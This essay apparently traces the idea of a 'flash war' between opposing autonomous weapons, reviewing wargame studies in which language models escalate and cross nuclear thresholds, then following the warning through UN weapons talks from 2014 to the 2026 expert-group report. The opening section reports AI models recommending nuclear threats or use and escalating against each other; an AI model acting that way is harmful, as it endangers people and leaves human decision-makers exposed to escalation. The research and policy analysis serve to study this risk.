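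Deadlines mattered a great deal. In games without one, GPT-5.2 lost to every other model it faced and crossed the tactical nuclear threshold 17 per cent of the time. In games with a deadline, it crossed the threshold every time and won 75 per cent. Payne acknowledged that he could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios containing them. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) supports his finding with a cleaner comparison. Four models played 320 games, 20 for each combination of model and condition, and every game ended in war when the players knew it would last exactly ten periods. Adding more actors also made war more common, while allowing communication made it rarer, cutting the rate for GPT-5 Mini by 45 percentage points.

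The two studies found different models to be the most aggressive. In Payne's open-ended games, Claude Sonnet 4 was consistently aggressive and GPT-5.2 was restrained. In the 320 games, GPT-5 was the most warlike model, with 96.3 per cent of its games ending in war, and Anthropic's Sonnet was the least, with 32.5 per cent. The studies used different OpenAI versions, but the design of the games is at least as likely to explain the different results.

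In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put 151 scenarios to eight models in many variations, asking each version five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for the Chinese model GLM. Most of these answers recommended threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9 per cent, but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation at all. Answers varied even when the prompt stayed the same, and all five agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. According to Jensen and colleagues, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a strike far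 less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

Each of these tests was a single question with no opponent to respond, so the benchmark cannot detect feedback. It is still relevant to whether either side could foresee an escalation, because a government that obtained a copy of its rival's advisory software and asked it the same question might get a different answer than its rival did.

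### Changing one side at a time

To isolate an interaction effect, a researcher has to hold one system fixed, change the other and compare how the pair behaves. It also helps to run each system against a scripted opponent that does not react to it. A system that escalates steadily against the script is aggressive on its own. If neither system escalates against the script but both do when they meet, the escalation comes from how they respond to each other.

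Payne's results include a small comparison between a model playing itself and models playing each other, all within a scenario about the credibility of an alliance. When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself, the game lasted the full 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, at 125 on the scale. When GPT-5.2 played Claude, the maximum was 575, well past the first use of nuclear weapons. Claude against Gemini reached 850. Testing GPT-5.2 only against itself would have made the scenario seem fairly safe.

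Claude climbed to 575 in that scenario, while GPT-5.2 mostly held back and never went above 250. These figures suggest that Claude escalated largely on its own, rather than the two players driving each other upwards as in the example of the patrol boats and the battery. Payne also reports only one game for each pairing, and nobody ran Claude against a scripted opponent to find out how far it would have climbed anyway.

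*Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024), from George Mason University's National Security Institute, describes an earlier game in which China faced a US National Security Council run by AI and another made up of people. The human council decided not to use force to defend Kinmen and Matsu, two island groups that Taiwan holds close to the Chinese coast, but it escorted ships through the Chinese blockade and told China that an attack on an American satellite was an act of war. China backed down. The AI council was more cautious, and China invaded Taiwan. Two games cannot establish that caution invites invasion, but the more restrained council ended up with the larger war, which is a reason not to judge a system by its own restraint alone.

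League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, also altered one side. The analysts, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had AI players lead two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, in a border dispute. At first the players set their own goals and described their moves in their own words. They avoided war, though they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. When the analysts gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war and carried out no nuclear demonstrations. The analysts then told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

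League and Dawson suggest that escalation in the earlier studies may have come from the objectives of the games rather than from the models. They say this tentatively because they ran each version only a few times and their set-up differed from Payne's in more than one way. They propose a few hundred runs with a single version of one model in one scenario, varying only the goals and the way players choose their moves. This would be a good and inexpensive way to find out why one model escalates, but testing the flash-war argument would also require two different systems that are each well behaved on their own.

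### Weapons against weapons

Even a perfect version of these experiments would test only strategic decisions. Payne's models produced some 780,000 words of reasoning, or about 1,200 words per player per turn, and because both sides moved at the same time, neither could react to the other until the next turn. A swarm that has to evade or shoot within a split second doesn't reason at length or wait for turns. The language-model games are relevant to software that advises leaders during a crisis, and perhaps to what governments would do after a clash between machines, but the machines in the clash would run on quite different software.

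No public test has set two independently developed autonomous weapons or swarms against each other to find out whether a small incident grows. Armed forces may have run such tests in secret, though they would have had to guess at the rival's software. Civilian researchers could avoid this problem by having two teams write control rules for imaginary boats and batteries without seeing each other's work. A simulator could then run thousands of encounters, first between each team's system and a scripted opponent, then between the two teams' systems. This would replace the invented response rates with measured ones for at least some plausible designs, though it would not show how often real weapons would escalate.

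States began discussing autonomous weapons at the UN in 2014, six years before RAND published its war game and nearly ten years before the first of these language-model studies. The delegates who first heard about flash wars there had the argument and the comparison with financial markets, but no simulations to consult.

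## How the warning reached the UN weapons talks, 2014 to 2017

The first UN meeting on autonomous weapons, held in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014, had no session on international security. According to the list in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2014 CCW Meeting of Experts* (2014), delegates spent the four days on technology, ethics, law and military operations. (Reaching Critical Will is the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom.) Scharre was among the opening speakers, but he spoke about whether existing weapons were becoming more autonomous.

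Delegates came closest to agreement on "meaningful human control", roughly the idea that a person should have real authority over each attack. Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda* (2014) called it the main point of common ground. Article 36's *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW* quotes the chair's draft report, according to which many speakers thought the notion "could be useful to address the question of autonomy".

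However, human control concerns a person and that person's own weapon, so delegates who asked only about control had no particular reason to ask about the other side's systems.

### Two groups with one warning

At the second expert meeting, from 13 to 17 April 2015, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) and Scharre's think tank, CNAS, both raised the danger of opposing systems interacting. ICRAC, an association of scientists, lawyers and policy experts, wanted a ban, but CNAS did not.

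ICRAC's memorandum to delegates, *LAWS* (2015), set out ten problems for global security. One was "unpredictability of interaction". ICRAC argued that when a device meets a hostile one running unknown software, the result is "scientifically impossible to predict". Another was "accidental conflict", in which one state's very fast defences meet another's equally fast autonomous weapons and start a war before anyone can react. ICRAC listed coding errors and malfunctions separately, under cyber vulnerability. It therefore distinguished interaction effects from single-system failures more clearly than most later writers did.

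"Scientifically impossible" is an overstatement, because anyone who had both programs could run them against each other and learn a good deal. But rivals keep their software secret, which is enough to support ICRAC's argument.

On 13 April, the physicist Mark Gubrud read ICRAC's opening statement, warning that autonomous weapons "may interact unpredictably and contribute to regional and global destabilization" (ICRAC, 2015). The warning took up half a sentence, among appeals to human dignity and humanitarian law. Three days later, ICRAC's Peter Asaro raised a different danger in reply to a question from China. He said that autonomous weapons would create new ways to mount mass attacks on strategically important sites, which would increase the risk of pre-emptive strikes, even nuclear ones (ICRAC, 2015). This is a problem of crisis stability, because a government could strike first out of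 fear even if no autonomous weapons had interacted.

Scharre spoke on the same day as Gubrud. In the text of his talk, CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), he asked delegates to separate legal problems from those that would remain even if every weapon complied with the law. "Some things are legal and moral, but unwise," he told them. He added that someone concerned about civilian deaths can be fairly relaxed about autonomous weapons under the sea or in space, where there are few or no civilians, but that weapons in those places could be "quite troubling" for someone concerned about stability. This was an awkward message for a convention whose general rules deal with what weapons do to people.

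He then turned to the Flash Crash. He said autonomous weapons could produce unexpected results by interacting with an uncontrolled environment "and with each other", and that hacking, false data, human error or malfunction could make matters worse. In his account, the trouble can start without a malfunction. Because countries are unlikely to share their algorithms, he wanted them to discuss "rules of the road". He concluded, "A 'flash war' would benefit no one."

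Those few sentences meet all three tests for a diplomatic text. Scharre named a risk between opposing systems that could arise without a malfunction. He also asked for a measure that states would have to work out together, though he did not specify any of the rules.

*Autonomous Weapons at the UN* (Scharre, Horowitz and Sayler, 2015), a CNAS briefing paper for the same delegates, was more cautious. It warned that interaction between complex autonomous systems could lead to unintended escalation in a crisis. It suggested fail-safes such as "human circuit breakers", which a country can install without consulting anyone, whereas the SEC's circuit breakers had bound every trader. It also said that automated missile defences might strengthen stability by making an attack less attractive. It recommended that states examine strategic stability more closely, perhaps in a working group.

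Also that week, CNAS published *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* (2015), a summary of an essay about the runaway textbook price on Amazon. It gives the two sellers' formulas. One program set its price at 1.27059 times its competitor's, and the other slightly undercut the first by setting its price at 0.9983 times as much. The product of the two figures is about 1.268, so the price rose by roughly 27 per cent each round, and a book that started at $100 would need about 52 rounds to reach $23.6 million. The second seller's rule seems as if it should lower prices, and it corresponds to System A in the earlier illustration, which always returned less force than it received.

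### Who said it first

During the meeting, Gubrud described the background in a blog post for The New Atlantis (2015). At a recent CNAS roundtable hosted by Scharre, he had stressed the danger of armed systems from different nations interacting and compared it to the Flash Crash (which he misdated to March 2010). He wrote that the stock market recovered most of its loss, but that there would be no similar recovery if major powers were involved in a "flash war". His wording does not make clear whether he used the term at the roundtable or only in the post.

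The roundtable evidently came before Scharre's talk, so Scharre had heard the comparison from Gubrud by then. He may well have known it already, because CNAS had published its briefing paper on 7 April and Gubrud gave no date for the roundtable. The paper includes the comparison but not the phrase. Gubrud wrote that some critics, himself included, had been talking about the problem "for years", though he cited no examples in the post. He credited Scharre with genuine concern and with getting ahead of most of "his own community of hawkish liberals".

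Scharre's talk of 13 April is the earliest dated use of "flash war" in these documents, but that is weak evidence that he coined it. "Flash crash" had been in use for five years, and anyone worried about military robots could have adapted it.

### Rules of the road or a ban

Scharre and Gubrud agreed about the danger but drew opposite conclusions. According to Gubrud, Scharre wanted multilateral negotiations on rules of the road and "firebreaks" for armed autonomous systems. Speaking for ICRAC in the meeting, Gubrud asked whether such talks would be as much an effort to legalise killer robots as to make them safe.

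The case for rules rather than a ban starts with existing weapons, such as the Phalanx automatic missile defence, which governments were unlikely to give up. ICRAC's scenario of accidental war includes one state's fast defences, so a ban only on weapons that go out and hunt for targets could leave in service one of the two systems that make the scenario dangerous. A ban wide enough to cover missile defences would lose whatever stability they provide. Rules might also attract governments that would refuse a ban, and those governments are the most likely to field the weapons.

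Gubrud's side has a strong argument about timing. No country had said in April 2015 that it was building autonomous weapons, so giving them up would have been fairly cheap. It becomes expensive once armed forces have bought them and built war plans around them. Diplomats who negotiate how two robot fleets should pass each other have also accepted that there will be two robot fleets, and a government that follows the rules can present its compliance as proof that its weapons are responsible. And the secrecy that Scharre cited counts against his own remedy, because a rival cannot check a rule about how software behaves without seeing the software. (A ban has much the same problem, since a drone that waits for human approval can look identical to one that doesn't.)

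Gubrud conceded that if states did field automated networks of sensors and weapons against each other, he would want them to be talking, though he doubted that they would succeed in time. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether a ban was attainable, and neither man had much evidence on that. States had still not agreed on a ban by November 2026, so it would have been unwise to wait for one before discussing rules. Gubrud's worry about legitimacy still applies, though narrow rules might have addressed it. For example, states could agree on how close uncrewed boats may come to foreign warships without deciding whether the boats' weapons are acceptable.

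The ban suited the CCW as a topic because the treaty bans or restricts particular weapons. Its parties had already prohibited blinding lasers through a protocol, and ICRAC returned to that precedent the following year, pointing out that the prohibition had not harmed civilian laser products such as DVD players. Rules for encounters between rival forces had no obvious place in such a treaty.

### Strategic risk and accidents, 2016

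The third expert meeting, from 11 to 15 April 2016, put security on the agenda. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016) counted representatives of 94 countries, up from 87 in 2014 and 90 in 2015. The programme from UNODA (2016) assigned eight of its 34 expert speakers to security. Four of them, including Jayantha Dhanapala of the Pugwash Conferences and Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's PIR Center, were given an afternoon to discuss whether LAWS might destabilise regions or the world. The other four had two hours the next morning to discuss proliferation and military value. Security received considerably more attention than in 2014, though well short of the working group that CNAS had suggested.

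Scharre was not on that programme, but he spoke at a lunchtime side event on the first day, organised by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous institute within the UN. UNIDIR's invitation, *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), said that discussion of risk had concentrated on legal and ethical problems that would arise if the weapons worked as intended, while "technological, strategic and unintentional risks" had received little attention. Scharre called his talk "Flash War: Autonomous weapons and strategic stability", reusing a phrase from the end of his 2015 talk. His think tank's statement to the meeting that same day, CNAS's *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), concentrated on the role of the human and argued against bans based on current technology.

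The next day Altmann, a theorist of the subject and ICRAC's deputy chair, made the point in the main meeting. Speaking for ICRAC (2016), he said that people often overlooked "the interaction between two opposing fleets" and that nobody could ever test it. He mentioned unreliable weapons separately and again called for a ban.

At the UNIDIR event, the institute's John Borrie spoke about accidents. His slides, *Unintentional risks* (Borrie, 2016), defined such risks as those that arise if weapons "do not behave in ways intended by their designers and operators". The patrol boats and the battery in the strait fall outside that definition, and they do not fit well into the legal and ethical discussion either. The problem they pose belonged under strategic risk, which UNIDIR had kept as a separate item at the event.

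UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Parts of such a system interact in ways that operators can't see. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators disbelieved some instruments because the readings did not fit their understanding of how the plant could work. Backup features can make this worse by adding more parts that interact. UNIDIR concluded that human supervision could not by itself prevent unintended harm, because a supervisor may not understand what the machine is doing in time to correct it. This conclusion was awkward for delegates who had settled on human control as their common ground.

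UNIDIR also compared autonomous weapons with self-driving cars. Google's cars had covered more than two million kilometres on real roads, and the company still wanted much more testing before selling them. UNIDIR found it hard to imagine equivalent testing for autonomous weapons. Testing for a flash war would be even harder, because an adversary will not take part in the tests.

In a diagram of possible causes of failure in an autonomous weapon, UNIDIR included "inadvertent interactions ('flash war')" alongside hacking, spoofing and jamming. It listed unintended escalation as a possible outcome of failure, together with friendly fire and civilian casualties. Flash war can count as a cause of failure here because UNIDIR used the term broadly enough to cover unanticipated situations on the battlefield. But the diagram has a single weapon at its centre, so an engineer who used it as a guide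 would look for a fault in that weapon or its surroundings. In a later paper on definitions, which reused the title of its side event, UNIDIR listed strategic stability as a separate concern from technology and law.

The 2016 programme placed "predictability" under the definition of LAWS. Wendell Wallach, a Yale ethicist who spoke in that session, wrote in IEET's *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* that a predictable weapon does what its users anticipate within the limits of its task. He added that an unanticipated event, force or resistance can change the behaviour of even a highly predictable system. An enemy's machine could be such a force. As part of a definition, however, predictability is a property of the weapon alone, so a state could certify it without considering any particular opponent.

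### What survived into the official results

The chair of the talks could record an expert's warning in a report without committing any government to it. In the 2015 mandate, the parties asked the chair to report "under his or her own responsibility" and to reflect the discussions objectively (reproduced in UNODA, 2015). For 2016, Ambassador Michael Biontino of Germany reported in a personal capacity, while recommendations for further work needed consensus (UNODA, 2016).

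Speakers at the 2015 meeting came away with control and law as their themes. The American statement on overarching issues, U.S. Delegation's *CCW Informal Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2015), began with compliance with the law and the danger that governments might use such weapons to repress their own people. One invited expert did discuss strategic stability, but meant arms races and the spread of small, cheap weapons to armed groups (Duck of Minerva, *The New Mineshaft Gap*, 2015). Even CNAS's closing statement that Friday, *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons on Way Ahead* (2015), left out interaction between opposing systems. It described human judgment over the use of force as the common theme of the week, although Scharre had warned the same delegates about a flash war four days earlier.

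Summaries of the 2016 meeting are much the same, despite its two sessions on security. Two attendees wrote in Just Security's *The International Discussion Continues* (2016) that four issues from the first meeting still best described the talks: definitions, human control, accountability and weapons review. *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* (2016) lists almost the same issues and describes them as unchanged over three years. Altmann had reason to say that interaction was overlooked, and he and Sauer still wrote in 2017 that strategic stability had received "comparably little systematic attention".

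Biontino presented his report to a preparatory meeting on 1 September 2016. Reaching Critical Will's *From killer robots to incendiary weapons* lists the risk of an arms race and the use of transparency to build confidence among the security matters in the 2016 results. An arms race is a rivalry over what states buy, and it can go on for decades without two machines ever meeting. So on this account the official results name no risk between opposing systems, and they do not address harm without malfunction. Transparency is more relevant to the third question, because it is a step rivals can take towards each other. But it would reduce the risk of a flash war only if states disclosed how their systems respond when challenged, which is the information they guard most closely. A state could also count as transparent by publishing its procedure for legal review, which would not reduce that risk.

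Little of the warning got through, because the people who pressed it were campaigners and think-tank experts, who had no votes, and because they disagreed about the remedy. A sympathetic delegate would have heard one group ask for a ban and the other for rules that nobody had yet drafted. By contrast, supporters and opponents of a ban could both endorse the idea of human control.

The CCW's Review Conference of December 2016 gave the GGE ten days of meetings in 2017 and told it to follow the recommendations agreed that spring (United Nations, *Final report*, 2017). Scharre addressed the new group on 15 November 2017. To illustrate rapid change, he cited AlphaGo Zero, a successor to the Go program that had beaten human champions. After three days of playing only against itself, it beat the program's 2016 version by 100 games to none. Because technology was moving so fast, Scharre advised states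 to ask which decisions in war require human judgment (*Remarks by Paul Scharre to the United Nations Group of Governmental Experts*, 2017). He mentioned a "strategic rationale" for keeping people involved, but did not discuss opposing systems, escalation or rules of the road.

Scharre's remarks fill barely a page, but he still held to the argument and set it out at length in *Army of None* the following April.

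## The texts of the UN expert group, 2017 to 2026

By the time *Army of None* came out in April 2018, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) had begun to write down agreed language. Its most important texts are the guiding principles of 2019, a report of 2023, the rolling text of December 2025 and a final report of September 2026. All four depended on consensus, so they show what the United States, Russia, China and India could all accept. The first three contain nothing about opposing systems reacting to each other, and the chair did not mention the subject when he presented the fourth.

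### From concerns to principles

In its brief 2017 conclusions, the group said that IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons and that states remain responsible for the weapons they deploy. Delegates agreed on ten possible guiding principles in 2018 and added an eleventh, on "human-machine interaction", in 2019. That phrase refers to operators and their own weapon, not to opposing systems.

Most of the principles deal with law and responsibility. People must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. States should review new weapons for legality and assess risks during design and testing. Under one principle, which covers security more broadly, states should consider hacking, false data, proliferation and the chance that terrorists will acquire the weapons.

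The 2018 report also recorded concerns that delegations had raised but the whole group had not adopted, including harm to civilians, hacking, terrorism, damage to confidence in civilian technology, arms races and a lower threshold for using force. The principles covered hacking, terrorism and civilian technology, but not arms races or the lower threshold, which concern how rival states behave towards each other. A warning about opposing systems would have belonged with these last two, although neither is the same as a flash war.

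In 2019 the group agreed on a list of risks for developers to weigh. Civilian casualties came first, followed by unintended engagements, loss of control over the system, proliferation, and acquisition by terrorists. The group also suggested remedies, including testing, legal review, training and rules of engagement, any of which a country could carry out alone.

The 2023 report kept to the same subjects. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*, the group concluded that states must comply with international law throughout a weapon's life. It also advised states to limit, when necessary, the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. The delegates meant these limits to protect civilians, but the limits could also affect a flash war.

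Chairs have more freedom in their own summaries. Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, who chaired the group from 2024 to 2026, circulated one after the session of March 2026. He described it as an informal record and his own understanding of the work, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). A mention of escalation in such a summary would show that somebody had raised it, but not that the group had accepted it. The same is true of national papers such as Pakistan's, which reached the group as official documents but committed only Pakistan.

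### The rolling text of December 2025

In den Bosch introduced the rolling text in 2024 as a synthesis of states' proposals. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December 2025, has five parts: a characterisation of LAWS, the general rules of IHL, prohibitions and human control, measures over a weapon's life, and accountability. Consensus on the text was provisional, on the understanding that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed. The text contains no reference to escalation, stability or an opponent's systems.

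The text does address accidents, saying that states should provide understandable interfaces, clear instructions and proper training to reduce "the risk of unintended engagements". The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons also uses the term "unintended engagements". In the passages Scharre (2023) commented on, designers must consider the possible consequences of such an engagement when they build in safety features, protection against tampering and technology that staff can audit. Both documents are meant to help people understand and control their own side's weapon.

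These measures would have nothing to correct in the strait example. The battery and the boats all hit the kind of target their owners built them to hit, so a war could start without any unintended engagement.

The passages on bias have the same limitation, because they cover only flaws in one side's equipment or crew. Under these passages, states should reduce bias in their data and guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

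The third part comes closer, prohibiting states from using LAWS unless they can foresee the effects of an attack and keep them within the limits IHL sets. It would be hard to win a case that nobody can anticipate what will happen when two fleets with secret software meet, and that commanders therefore may not send them. The effects commanders must anticipate under IHL are mainly those of their own attack on civilians and civilian property, and the enemy's return fire is the enemy's attack. If the two fleets met far from any civilians, the rule would restrain them very little.

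States should also test their weapons, including in realistic simulations of the places where the weapons will operate, though testers would have to guess how any opponent would behave.

The text contains few measures for rival states to carry out together. It encourages states to share their legal review practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. Each state must also have internal mechanisms for investigating incidents that may involve violations of IHL. If two navies' machines exchanged fire lawfully for half a minute, this provision would not require either navy to investigate or to share findings with the other.

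So the drafters named no risk arising between opposing systems and did not address harm that occurs without a malfunction. Exchanging legal practices does involve more than one state, but two governments could describe their review procedures to each other in detail and still not know how their weapons would react to each other.

### The final report of September 2026

In den Bosch turned the rolling text into a draft report on 7 July 2026 and held three informal consultations on it in August. The last session opened on 31 August with 30 hours of meeting time left. The group adopted the report by consensus on the evening of Friday 4 September, after the chair had stopped the clock to gain time.

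The December version included a paragraph saying that states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that cannot comply with IHL. On 3 September, according to the United Nations transcript, the chair said that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it was treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. He removed the paragraph. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the decision, but none of them blocked the report.

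The characterisation of LAWS also changed. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by Aurel Sari, quotes the new version, which begins "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. Earlier drafts had required the components to be "functionally integrated". The chair thought the new wording meant essentially the same thing. Sari doubts this, because it could cover a loose network in which a sensor, an analysis program and a weapon work together in changing arrangements.

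On Sari's reading, a LAWS would include some software outside the weapon. The talks have been restricted to weapons, which has kept advisory programs out. This reading would ease that restriction slightly, but a program that only advises a human commander would still fall outside. The components must also operate together, which in practice means they belong to the same side. Two hostile fleets may drive each other's behaviour, but they do not operate together in this sense.

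The patrol boats and the battery would probably both qualify as LAWS. According to another United Nations transcript, the chair said on 4 September that the characterisation depends on a system's capability, not its purpose. He added that a system remains within it if the system itself chooses which objects to attack within a category of targets. A battery that fires at any boat that keeps coming makes that choice. The rules that follow the characterisation, however, deal with each machine separately.

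The following week, In den Bosch presented the report to the committee preparing the Review Conference. His speech, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, is the best guide to how far the final report differs from the rolling text. He listed the same subjects as in December: the characterisation, the application of IHL with its prohibitions, human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life, and responsibility and accountability. The speech could have left out details, so it is better evidence of the report's subjects than of its exact wording. But he was presenting three years of achievements and would have had good reason to mention an agreed passage on escalation.

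The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes IHL and is separate from the scientists' group ICRAC, had already reviewed the July draft. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC welcomed a requirement that LAWS be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and supported testing in "realistic and variable operational environments". These safeguards would be useful, but they would make a weapon more predictable to its owner, and an opponent would learn nothing from them unless the owner chose to share the results.

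A few hours before the adoption, Türkiye said that the text did not rule out autonomous functions "for self-protection and navigation" within limits that a person had authorised beforehand. It also rejected any reading that required constant, direct human control. No one took the floor to disagree, though the statement set out only Türkiye's understanding. The statement matters for a flash war because self-protection is the function most likely to keep an exchange going, since each side's machines would be firing to protect themselves.

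The question of how to review software updates also remained unsettled. The December text had called for legal review of changes that significantly affect how a weapon finds and attacks targets. After the adoption, France and the United States listed the review of modified weapons among the subjects that needed more work. In the numerical illustration, an update to system B turned a fading exchange into a growing one. A legal review could correctly approve such an update, and the other side would not learn of it.

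### Whether limits written for civilians would slow the machines

A defender of the GGE can reply that the limits in these texts would help anyway. Under the December version, states should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that a weapon can undertake by itself, and make sure that they can deactivate it in time. On 3 September the chair described the paragraph on control measures as essentially the language of 2023, with added detail to make it practical. The reply deserves a proper answer because a rule can end an exchange whatever its original purpose.

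A limit on the **number of engagements** would have the most effect. In the growing exchange from the illustration, B answers with 1.5. If A's owner lets A reply five times and then requires a person's approval, the exchange ends soon afterwards, even though B has no limit. The table compares this limit with relying on an officer to notice the exchange and switch A off, assuming each round trip takes two seconds.

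| When A stops | A's total fire | B's total fire |
|---|---|---|
| After 5 replies, at its limit | about 10 units | about 15 units |
| After 15 replies, when an officer acts at 30 seconds | about 87 units | about 131 units |
| After 20 replies, when an officer acts at 40 seconds | about 225 units | about 338 units |

However, the text contains no number, and a navy that feared losing its boats would be tempted to choose a high one. It is also unclear whether the limit applies to each weapon or to a whole force. If it applies to each weapon, forty boats with five engagements each could still carry out 200. One engagement can also be either a single shot or a heavy salvo.

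**Deactivation.** Switching a weapon off by hand works well in slow exchanges but badly in fast ones, as the table suggests. The drafters also mentioned weapons that deactivate themselves, which could work at machine speed. A boat that deactivated itself ten seconds after its first shot would give commanders a pause like the five-second one in Chicago. Unlike the Chicago pause, which stopped every trader, this one would stop only the boats whose owner had installed it, and it might leave them as easy targets.

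**Duration.** A six-hour limit on a patrol would not interrupt an exchange that lasts 40 seconds, but it would have some value because it would reduce the time in which an encounter could happen. If each round trip took an hour, the same limit could stop A after six replies, when its latest reply had grown to only about three units. But people would have time to stop such a slow exchange themselves.

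A limit on area can keep a clash in one strait from spreading along the coast. It can also prevent the clash if the two sides' perimeters do not touch. The December text does not require states to tell each other where their perimeters are, so two navies could each draw a sensible one across the same water. To avoid that, they would need to exchange maps, which would be a confidence-building measure.

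**Types of target.** The December text would confine LAWS to military objects, and the ICRC wanted to go further and restrict them to objectives that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships. This restriction is a good idea because it would protect civilians, since these targets are much less likely than others to turn out to be civilian. But it does not reduce the risk of escalation, because the enemy's radars and warships are also the targets most likely to shoot back automatically, or to lead the enemy's leaders to think that a larger attack has begun.

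The December text would bar a system from significantly changing its mission parameters unless a person is involved. This would guard against the risk that worries Leys, that a weapon might learn to strike first. It would not affect the boats and the battery, which follow the same simple rules throughout.

Together, the limits could make a flash war smaller, and a country could gain some of the benefit by adopting them alone. They would do much less to prevent the first shots, and they would not help leaders decide whether those shots meant war. The purpose of the rules still matters, because it affects how strictly commanders would set the limits. A commander who wants to protect civilians needs tight limits in a city but can accept loose ones at sea, where there are few civilians. Yet Scharre had warned delegates in 2015 to worry about stability at sea, among other places.

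### Why the group left escalation out

The CCW's focus on IHL explains much of the omission. The mandate, reprinted in United Nations (2025), placed the work "in the context of the objectives and purpose of the Convention". In September 2026 the United Kingdom praised the CCW for grounding the talks in IHL, and the United States congratulated the group on reaching consensus about some of the most complex issues in IHL. UNODA listed seven side events or series for the two 2026 sessions, on subjects such as procurement, human control and investors, and none of the listings mentioned escalation. UNIDIR, which had included strategic risk in its 2016 event, held workshops in which delegates applied IHL to combat scenarios.

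But the mandate allowed a broader subject than the one the group seems to have settled on over the years. Under the same convention, delegates had agreed in 2019 to consider proliferation and terrorism, neither of which concerns what a weapon does to its victims. Both are missing from the December 2025 text. In September 2026, Armenia regretted that the revised draft contained nothing on the transfer and diversion of autonomous weapons.

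The consensus rule explains deletions better than omissions. When the chair removed the paragraph on making and transferring weapons, its supporters complained. Austria later said that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes to the table at the last minute. Deleting an agreed warning about escalation would probably have drawn a complaint too. Panama complained about practical guidance on human control and about ethics, while France listed modified weapons, testing and accountability. Neither mentioned escalation. However, diplomats may not draft a passage that they expect a colleague to veto. That would leave no trace in a transcript, so the consensus rule cannot be ruled out as an explanation.

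Campaigners concentrated on issues other than escalation. The ICRC proposed two substantive additions to the July draft: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting targets to objectives that are military by nature. Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that campaigns for a treaty, focused on responsibility in *Box V* (2026). In *Box IV* (2026), it wanted to delete a phrase that set the measures over a weapon's life apart from states' legal obligations. These were reasonable choices for organisations that exist to protect people, but they left nobody lobbying as hard about encounters between machines. A campaign about escalation might have failed too, since campaigners did not get the ban on targeting people that they wanted most.

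Resistance by the great powers mainly affected the legal force of the result. Russia told the preparatory committee in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that states should choose their own forms of human control. That position would make it hard to agree on a rule about how freely a weapon may return fire, but it is less clear why it would rule out a one-sentence warning in a non-binding report. The United States even proposed voluntary exchanges on how states carry out their IHL obligations, and called them a confidence-building measure. Türkiye insisted that the report must not require anyone to share source code or training data. This points to a more specific obstacle, since a government would need such information to foresee how two systems would interact.

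States' habit of treating the group as a forum for international humanitarian law seems the best explanation, and campaign priorities reinforced it. Pakistan had raised the danger, so delegations knew about it. But a warning gets into the text only if a government is willing to bargain for it during the last nights of drafting, when every other delegation is defending a paragraph of its own.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

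The GGE recommended to the Review Conference that the parties endorse the agreed elements, without prejudice to later discussions, and decide by consensus how the group's work should continue. Austria warned in September that another mandate for discussion would settle nothing, and South Africa wanted a clear mandate to negotiate. India preferred further deliberation and an exchange of experience. The United States asked for several years, more meetings and perhaps subgroups on legal and technical questions.

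Support for negotiations had been growing. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) reported that 42 states delivered a joint statement at the September 2025 session. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, 66 of them parties to the CCW. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) argued that the final report did not reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient foundation. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* raised the campaign's count to 98. As Jurist noted, that figure includes states that were only open to a binding instrument, so it isn't directly comparable with the 70.

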